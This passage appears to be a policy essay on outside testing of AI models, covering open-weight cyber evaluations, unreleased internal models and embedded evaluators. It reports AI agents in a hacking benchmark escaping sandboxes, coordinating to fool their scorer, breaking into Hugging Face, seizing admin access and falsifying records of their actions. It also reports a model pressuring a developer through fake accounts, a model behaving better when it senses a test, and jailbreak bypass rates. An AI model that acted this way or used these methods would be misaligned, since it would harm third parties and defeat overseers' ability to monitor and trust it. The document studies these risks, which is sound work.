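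The outside assessors only reviewed this method. A reviewer can point out a missing attack, but can't easily tell whether the staff who carried out the method tried as hard as a determined attacker would. OpenAI had far more money and skill than most attackers, so its failure to reach the threshold is fairly reassuring. However, attackers can keep trying for years, with training methods and tools that did not exist in August 2025.

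The Chinese developer Z.ai has since given an example of how much further training can add. It released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page for the newer model, says that both use the same base model and that every improvement came from later training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on benchmarks for exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai says its hacking ability developed faster than the company expected. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found the newer model more than twice as good at writing attack code. Few outsiders have Z.ai's resources, so a criminal might not get the same gains from GLM-5.2. But anyone who tested GLM-5.2 as released would have greatly underestimated what a capable team could make from the same base model.

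### The days before the weights come out

In the summer of 2026, two Chinese developers announced their models before publishing the weights, which left a short time for testing before the release became irreversible. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined the hosted model together and published their results on July 23.

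The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main tests. In the first, models had to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The most serious result was running code of the attacker's choice, which Kimi K3 never achieved and the most capable models achieved for 20 of the flaws on average. The second test was a simulated attack on a small company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would probably be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

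Moonshot released the full model on July 27 as planned, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). It had no overwhelming reason to stop, since the results put Kimi K3 well behind the best hosted models. Four days would also have been very little time to strengthen the safeguards.

UK AISI and CAISI tested a model that the public could already use, but a bad result could still have influenced the decision to publish the weights. A skilled outsider with an ordinary account could have done some of the same work. So if a developer offers a hosted version first, outside testing can partly replace early access. It can't fully replace it, because ordinary customers usually can't fine-tune a hosted model freely and so can't examine the worst version that fine-tuning could produce. Even the two centres ran only some of their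 tests, because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

Z.ai was more openly worried about GLM-5.3. On August 14 it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai evidently thought that selected evaluators could do something before the release that the public could not do afterwards.

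The two weeks do not seem to have produced strong safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the comparison. Better refusals would have helped only until somebody trained the model to stop refusing. It would have been more useful to estimate in those two weeks what attackers could do with a modified GLM-5.3, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but neither Z.ai nor Moonshot appears to have published such a study.

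### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, which NIST now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has tested Chinese open-weight models since 2025. In its first such evaluation, it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, and in April 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

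CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of the centre's methods. The centre downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it did not need Z.ai's cooperation. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building exploits with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

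Some of the results favoured Z.ai. CAISI tested for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to take control of an AI agent that reads it. None of the publicly available attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it was probably more resistant than other open-weight models.

CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its refusal training removed. It calls its misuse results a lower bound because they measure only what people can get by prompting. Anyone can test the most dangerous version of an open-weight model after release, but an evaluator still has to choose to do the work and pay for it.

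CAISI finished the assessment 22 days after the release of GLM-5.2, and NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, published it nine days later. By then, no finding could keep the model from anyone who wanted it. Companies that host GLM-5.2 for customers could still add filters, buyers could choose a different model for sensitive work, and people who maintain important software could learn how good attackers' tools had become.

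Outside testing after release can help a developer improve its next model, but only if the developer acts on what the testers find. Z.ai had four weeks between the publication of the findings and the announcement of its next model, GLM-5.3, yet Fasano and colleagues concluded that the new model had no meaningful safeguards against misuse. CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on September 17, about three weeks after the weights were released.

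### In favour of open weights

Open weights also let outsiders examine a model more thoroughly than nearly any hosted one. Researchers can study its internal activity, fine-tune it and run it as often as they can afford, without needing an account that someone could close. The developer also can't change the model halfway through an experiment. Some of UK AISI's safety research requires access to weights. If every leading model were hosted, only selected evaluators could do such work, and only as far as each developer allowed.

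Outsiders can test an open-weight model soon after its release. Within about nine weeks of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, CAISI, Anthropic, Japan's AI Safety Institute and the security firm Irregular had all published tests of it. Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, and that it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Open weights therefore improve testing after release, but the results are less useful for preventing harm because the weights cannot be recalled.

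Whether the inability to recall a model matters depends on how much harm its release makes possible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what people could already do with other technology. If a search engine provides the same dangerous information, withholding the model does not make anyone safer. They also want analysts to consider existing defences and how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. They applied this approach to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found most of the research too incomplete to establish the marginal risk.

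This seems the right standard, but the answer depends on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues start from the risk that exists without open models, while OpenAI, in its second question about gpt-oss, compared the model with other available open models. OpenAI's comparison is reasonable for one company, since holding back gpt-oss would do little good if attackers could use a rival's model. But if every developer uses that baseline, each release can seem harmless while the total risk keeps growing. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the exploit-building test, and Kimi K3 scored 32% a month later. A month after that, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. A developer that compared its model only with the latest open rival would have seen a smaller increase than attackers gained over the whole summer.

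Price also affects how useful a model is to an attacker. UK AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against the most dramatic predictions of attacks, but it covers less than six weeks, and serious attacks can take months to discover. Investigators may also never learn which model an attacker used, since a model on a private computer leaves no records with its developer.

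### How much warning hosted models give

The best open-weight models have usually trailed the best hosted ones by some months, so a defender of open release can argue that tests of hosted models give advance warning. If a hosted model proves good at finding flaws in web browsers, browser makers can start repairing them before a similar open model appears.

The estimates of this gap compare the release date of an open model with that of a hosted model that performs about as well:

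| Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Estimated gap | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months | UK AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Overall ability | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall ability | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | UK AISI |
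| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months | UK AISI |

The eight-month figure comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The gap in hacking seems to have narrowed since 2025, and it may be smaller than these figures suggest. UK AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that its results are not evidence about abilities other than hacking.

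When it published these estimates, the institute declined to predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 soon came close on one measure. Blanco reports that in Anthropic's tests it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, so the gap on this measure was a little under five months.

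Defenders do not get all of that time. If evaluators need a month to test a hosted model and publish their results, a five-month gap leaves four months to prepare. That may be enough for a browser maker that can update its users automatically, but not for a hospital with old equipment that it can't easily replace. For biological weapons, even a year's warning might achieve little, because new vaccines take time to develop, test and manufacture.

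The warning also depends on somebody testing the hosted model early and with its safeguards off. Ordinary outside testers never had access to Mythos Preview, so they could not have warned anyone about it. Fable 5, the first public model in its class, came out less than 12 weeks before the weights of GLM-5.3, and its classifiers would have kept outsiders from measuring its full hacking ability. GPT-5.5 was publicly available, so testing it would have provided part of the warning. But CAISI could measure the full abilities of both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview because it had versions without the filters that public users face. People who use the gap to justify open releases therefore rely partly on selected evaluators, and fully replacing independent access before release with outside testing afterward would remove some of the warning.

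Hosted models give no warning of a dangerous ability if an open-weight model reaches it first. That could happen if an open-weight developer overtook the developers of hosted models or specialised in a field they had neglected. Even when hosted models are ahead, they give no warning of faults specific to one open-weight model, such as a hidden instruction to behave differently in certain circumstances. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

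### Monitoring instead of restriction

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), is the main US government study of whether to restrict open weights. The study concluded that the evidence was not strong enough either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

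The government has done part of this. According to CAISI, President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed it to study advanced Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. It now does so within weeks of a major release. Much less is known about who uses the models and for what. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, according to Guangming Online. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use them widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Its recommendations include building a competitive American alternative and finding out which models organisations are running.

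The NTIA's advice made more sense for the models of 2024, when evidence of danger was thin and many leading open-weight models came from Meta, an American company that a US rule could reach. A US restriction on publishing weights would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot in China. Wherever the developer is based, if evaluators monitoring a model discover that it is dangerous only after its weights are public, a government can restrict the developer's next model, but it can't take back the copies people already have.

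## Model versions that outside testers never reach

Outsiders can test nearly everything an attacker could use when a model's weights are open, but only what the developer offers them when the model is hosted. The last premise of the argument for replacement is that this limit does little harm, because the released version is the one that carries the risk. If that premise is false, a more dangerous version could stay in use inside the company even if outsiders found every flaw in the public model and the developer fixed each one within the hour.

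### METR's argument from 2025

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, challenged the safety policies of the time, which centred on a check just before public release. Companies check cars, toys and medicines in the same way, and METR thinks this works when the main danger is to the product's users. But a powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, and it can do so before it is released.

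METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before release. Someone could steal the weights and use the model with no restrictions. Employees could secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. Or the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it, possibly even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to computers outside the company.

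A company can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, and stop staff from misusing it by ending internal use. Neither step prevents theft, because anyone who breaks into the company's servers can still take the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

The argument also counts against relying on pre-release independent access. If staff start using a model three months before launch and evaluators receive it one month before, the risks of internal use begin two months before the evaluators can test the model. METR therefore wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast a model's abilities before training it. It also asked for better security, closer monitoring of internal use and more openness about unreleased models, though it conceded that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft. METR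 still considered pre-release testing probably necessary, but not enough.

METR's three dangers apply unevenly to the versions that the public doesn't see:

| Version | Who can use it | Theft | Deliberate misuse | Unintended actions by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in training | The training team | Possible once the weights are worth stealing | Unlikely, as few people can reach it | Possible if the model has tools while it trains |
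| In internal use | Staff, and agents working for them | Possible | Possible by staff | Possible, often with access to the company's code and computers |
| Helpful-only | Some staff and selected evaluators | Possible, and the thief has no refusals to remove | Easier than with other versions | Possible if someone gives it tools |
| Offered only to chosen partners | Staff of the developer and its partners | Possible | Possible at any partner | Possible on partners' systems too |
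| Shelved | Ideally nobody | Possible until the developer deletes the weights | Possible only if someone keeps access | None while it is switched off |

Public release adds a far larger number of users, some of them malicious, but it doesn't create the dangers in the table.

### The attack on Hugging Face

When METR made this argument, it was mostly a prediction. A real case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each AI agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and break into a piece of test software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that they would not hide what the models could do.

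*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that some agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for a way to cheat, these agents discovered that they could leave messages for agents in other sandboxes. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They organised joint projects to fool the program that scored them, and about 700 went on to attack the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, reached limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

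The agents ran on two models. One was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) describes as OpenAI's latest public model at the time. Its test copies had no classifiers and weaker safeguards than the public product. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) puts the unreleased model's share of the agents at 95%, which would leave about 60 on GPT-5.6 Sol. That share also depends on how many agents OpenAI started on each model, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to join in.

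OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. Agents in training runs began leaving one another notes in May, and around May 26 an internal team saw some of these notes, along with forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the agents' improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on July 4, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took that service offline, added protections and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were.

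Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own systems and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on July 20, nine days after they first broke into Hugging Face's production systems and eight weeks after OpenAI staff first saw signs of trouble. It told the public on July 21.

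An outside tester with a ChatGPT account could not have found this problem in the main model, because the public never had access to that model. OpenAI also says the system-level protections in its products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, which would mean the public version was better guarded than the internal one. In the same month, FAR.AI tested the public GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. That result was probably accurate, but it gave no information about what copies of the same model were doing inside OpenAI.

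Independent access before release would probably not have prevented the attack either. There were no plans to release the main model, so an evaluator with access only before releases would never have received it. Some of the early warnings came during training. The attack itself came during an evaluation, which is meant to make models safer, and the victim was the first outsider to notice the break-in.

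The investigation by Wijk and colleagues added to OpenAI's account. OpenAI first said that the agents had tried to get the answer key, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. They also found that the agents had created false records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale, which is worrying for anyone who has to rely on such transcripts.

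But the three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. They could not use the main model, so they could study what it had done but not test how it would behave in other situations. Their remit also excluded the events in May and a second episode on July 19. In the July episode, agents running on a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, regained administrator access inside OpenAI's systems.

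### Three other cases from 2026

In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, which kept it from most potential attackers but also from every ordinary outside tester. Some of the dangers METR describes remained. If each of the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing let 20 employees use the model, 4,000 people outside Anthropic would have had access to a version the public could not examine. The restriction was probably still right, because it gave those organisations time to repair their software, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only released versions carry risk.

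GPT-6.1 Astra was also unreleased when OpenAI shelved it in September. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, but it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cites reports of more deception and of trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's own tests stopped the launch, which outside testing after release cannot do. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Because OpenAI withheld the model, outsiders cannot examine it themselves and have to rely on the company's account of its faults.

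A shelved model can also remain a target for thieves. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running the research model responsible but kept its weights in restricted storage. Keeping the weights is useful for finding out what went wrong, but someone must keep guarding them.

The third case is harder to classify. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If the agent ran on a released model with its normal safeguards, outside testers might have found the same tendency, and the case doesn't count against the premise. If it ran on an internal version, only OpenAI or someone it gave access could have tested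 for the problem. In either case, the government was best placed to warn others about the agent but did not know about the breach for at least two months.

### What METR could learn about Anthropic

Most evidence about AI companies' internal use of their models comes from the companies themselves. METR has tried to provide an outside view. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the autumn, METR looked more closely at Anthropic.

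Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of July 15. The most capable was an internal-only model that the report calls Model 2, which was slightly better overall than Mythos 5. Outside testing after release would not reach such a model. The report rates the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as low. The previous edition rated it "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). For misalignment that Anthropic already knows about or that appears only in some contexts, the company considers catastrophe more likely to come from internal use than from external use.

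In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate" as a basis for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had cut from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

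The review is useful because it shows why the risk is low. If that is mainly because the models aren't yet capable enough to do great harm, the reason will stop holding as they improve. Outside testers could not have learned this about Model 2 or about Anthropic's monitoring by prompting Fable 5. However, the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, so they could criticise its reasoning but not check the facts behind it. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

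More access has produced better-informed conclusions, but not certainty. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in mid-October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal systems as its own risk team. In November METR published a review of another part of the risk report, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research, after seeing a private version of the report and a great deal of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

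The public can't check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR published a list of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. Much of the redacted evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite unsure how to combine it.

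*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or only taught it to pass the test. Cotra also thinks it is premature to talk about outsiders "verifying" safety claims, because companies don't yet make claims precise enough to verify. These problems limit what both selected evaluators and outside testers can conclude, and outside testers can see much less.

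### Reviews before staff use

OpenAI's rules already covered models that are dangerous before release. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, above "High", needs safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet that threshold for hacking. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

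Despite these measures, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The company's November policy requires reviews before staff use a model and before its release, and the most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also order a halt, which takes effect within 35 seconds.

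The review before staff use is close to what METR asked for in 2025. It covers a stage that neither a pre-release check nor public testing can reach in time. It would not have caught the first warnings in May, because those came from models still in training. The offline training rule is more relevant to models at that stage.

The 35-second halt helps only if staff decide to use it. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had seen the message board but advised against stopping the test, and nobody connected the agents with an attack for another 23 days. The automatic stop should help more, if the monitoring works. OpenAI still judges its own models in the reviews, so they can reduce the risk from internal versions without giving outsiders much new reason to believe that the risk is low.

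### Testing Fable 5 to learn about Mythos 5

A defender of relying on testing after release can reply that it reaches unreleased versions indirectly. A public model and an internal one often share the same underlying model, so a flaw that outsiders find in the public model may also exist in the internal one.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a favourable case for the reply because they differ mainly in their safeguards. If outsiders find that Fable 5 invents sources, misreads long documents or hides its mistakes when writing code, Mythos 5 very likely does the same. Anthropic and its partners can use those findings without giving anyone else access to Mythos 5.

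The reply works much less well for hacking, which is the reason Anthropic made two versions. When a request is blocked, an older model answers it, and a tester who doesn't notice may measure the wrong model. Anthropic's automated attacker completed far fewer tasks with Fable 5 than with the older Opus 4.8, so someone who didn't know about the classifiers might conclude that Fable 5 was worse at hacking. Testers learn almost nothing about Mythos 5 from a failed jailbreak of Fable 5, but they do learn something from a successful one, because Mythos 5 can presumably do whatever Fable 5 can do with its safeguards bypassed.

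Other versions differ in more than their safeguards. OpenAI notes that the model behind the July 19 episode came from the same family as Astra but had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. A shared base is therefore a better guide to what a model can do than to what it will try to do. Even ability can differ between models with a shared base, as it did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Behaviour can also depend on the setting. Andrea Baronchelli, another of the Science Media Centre's experts, said that testers cannot always predict what a group of agents will do by testing them one at a time. Few members of the public can run 1,200 agents together.

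The premise that models do harm only after release is most nearly true of harms that need a large public or a malicious customer. Grok's sexualised images and GPT-4o's flattery did their damage through released products, and METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many such harms, such as criminals using a model for hacking. The premise is false for theft, misuse by staff and unintended actions by the model, which can all happen before release. Testing after release misses more of these risks when a company's most capable model is unreleased. In mid-July, anyone with a subscription could test Fable 5, but Anthropic's most capable model was Model 2, which it had not released.

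## What pre-release access misses, and who controls each kind of testing

Evaluators selected for early access can test a model before its release, which outside testers can't do, but that doesn't mean early access could replace outside testing. The selected evaluators usually have only days or weeks with a model that is still changing, and its developer decides what they see and, in many cases, what they may publish.

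### Days or weeks, on the developer's terms

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. Evaluators have often had much less. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used an AI model to collect the access periods that companies and evaluators had disclosed, and then spot-checked them. Some examples:

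| Model | Evaluator | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many evaluations have no published duration, so these may not be typical. But a short period can prevent an evaluator from giving a formal assessment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, since they lack time to design new tests or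 repeat failed ones.

In January 2026 they knew of no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days. But in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI reported giving an outside evaluator more than five weeks, and Google DeepMind reported between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither company named its evaluators, so nobody else can ask them how they used the time.

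The survey also shows differences in what evaluators receive. OpenAI and xAI supplied helpful-only versions. Google DeepMind switched off only the filters around Gemini, and it capped the number of requests, though at a higher level than for customers. Charnock and colleagues found no case of a developer giving outsiders full access to the internals of a hosted model. Background information was limited too. OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict the company's own results, which is useful but much less so than seeing all of those results.

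Evaluators need permission to publish results from unreleased models. OpenAI has released extracts from its contracts, which make anything an evaluator produces with such a model confidential and require the company's written approval before publication. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. After release, the same evaluator can test the public version, as anyone can, and publish the results without asking. At Google DeepMind, the company's own experts wrote the internal reports using data from outside testers.

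### What more time would not fix

Evaluators who start earlier may test a model that differs from the released one, because developers often keep changing it until shortly before launch. Charnock and colleagues warn that in 20 business days a model may change so much that the results no longer apply to the released version. METR, for example, spent its week with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier version. Evaluators can repeat their most important tests on the final version, and OpenAI gave them GPT-5's launch candidates as well as earlier snapshots. But if a full assessment takes four weeks and the final version arrives three days before launch, they can repeat only a small part of it.

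Even a perfect test of the launch version goes out of date. Fable 5 had new safeguards within a month, and OpenAI considered the GPT-4o update that flattered users too minor for external testing. Performance can also improve considerably without any change to the model, because developers and customers can improve the software that gives it tools and divides its work into steps. Many customers write this software after launch. A developer could invite evaluators back for each of its own updates, but if it updated a model monthly and each assessment took 20 business days, the evaluators would be testing almost continuously and would still miss the software customers had built.

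Some uses of a model don't exist yet when evaluators test it before release. Evaluators who tested GPT-4o before its launch, for example, could not have observed how people would later confide in it. Longpre and colleagues count a large and varied public as the main strength of outside evaluation, and this advantage is clearest for uses that emerge after release.

### Models that notice the test

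Models increasingly show evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish a test from real use and adjust their behaviour, for instance by behaving more safely. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. Yet it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so evaluators who rely on the model to mention it will usually miss it.

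These figures don't show that Opus 4.6 behaved better because it recognised a test. An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on o3, an older OpenAI model, comes closer to showing this effect. The researchers edited the reasoning that o3 wrote out before acting. When they removed speculation that it was being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such speculation, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

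Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from passed tests. By the rule of three, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tests without a failure would normally conclude that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the model recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 200 provide any evidence, and the bound rises to 1.5%. Even that bound is too low if the tests the model doesn't recognise are also the least likely to reveal failures.

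Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators can't solve this problem with prompts and replies alone. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview, it found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for spoken awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same tools as the company's own staff, including the model's raw reasoning and internal activity, the ability to fine-tune the model, and a version with the awareness suppressed. Apollo does such evaluations for a living and would benefit from deeper access, but its argument seems right. Outsiders can't check a company's conclusions if they lack the methods the company needs to trust its own results.

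Deeper access does not always settle why a model behaved well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a UK AISI evaluation in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training had improved them or they had detected that it was a test.

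A model can still recognize that it is being tested after release. A jailbreak contest is also a test, and contestants can't look inside a hosted model to check whether it has recognized one. Ordinary use avoids this problem because it isn't a test. O'Brien therefore recommends better monitoring of released models, though he notes that few validated methods for this exist so far.

### Evaluators inside the company

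Selected evaluators have begun to ask to be embedded in AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of what testing a model's final version cannot catch. It adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to alarms.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators work inside the company, with access to its systems, documents and staff comparable to that of employees who do similar work. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The paper recommends running these assessments continuously and publishing a detailed report at least every quarter.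 Continuous access would largely solve the problem of developers changing a model after it is tested, but it would not show evaluators what customers build or how millions of people will use the product.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, but the programme OpenAI announced in November offers less. Transluce, one of the four organisations taking part, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and outsiders have no other way to learn about those models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the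 OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo has a longer assignment, with six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

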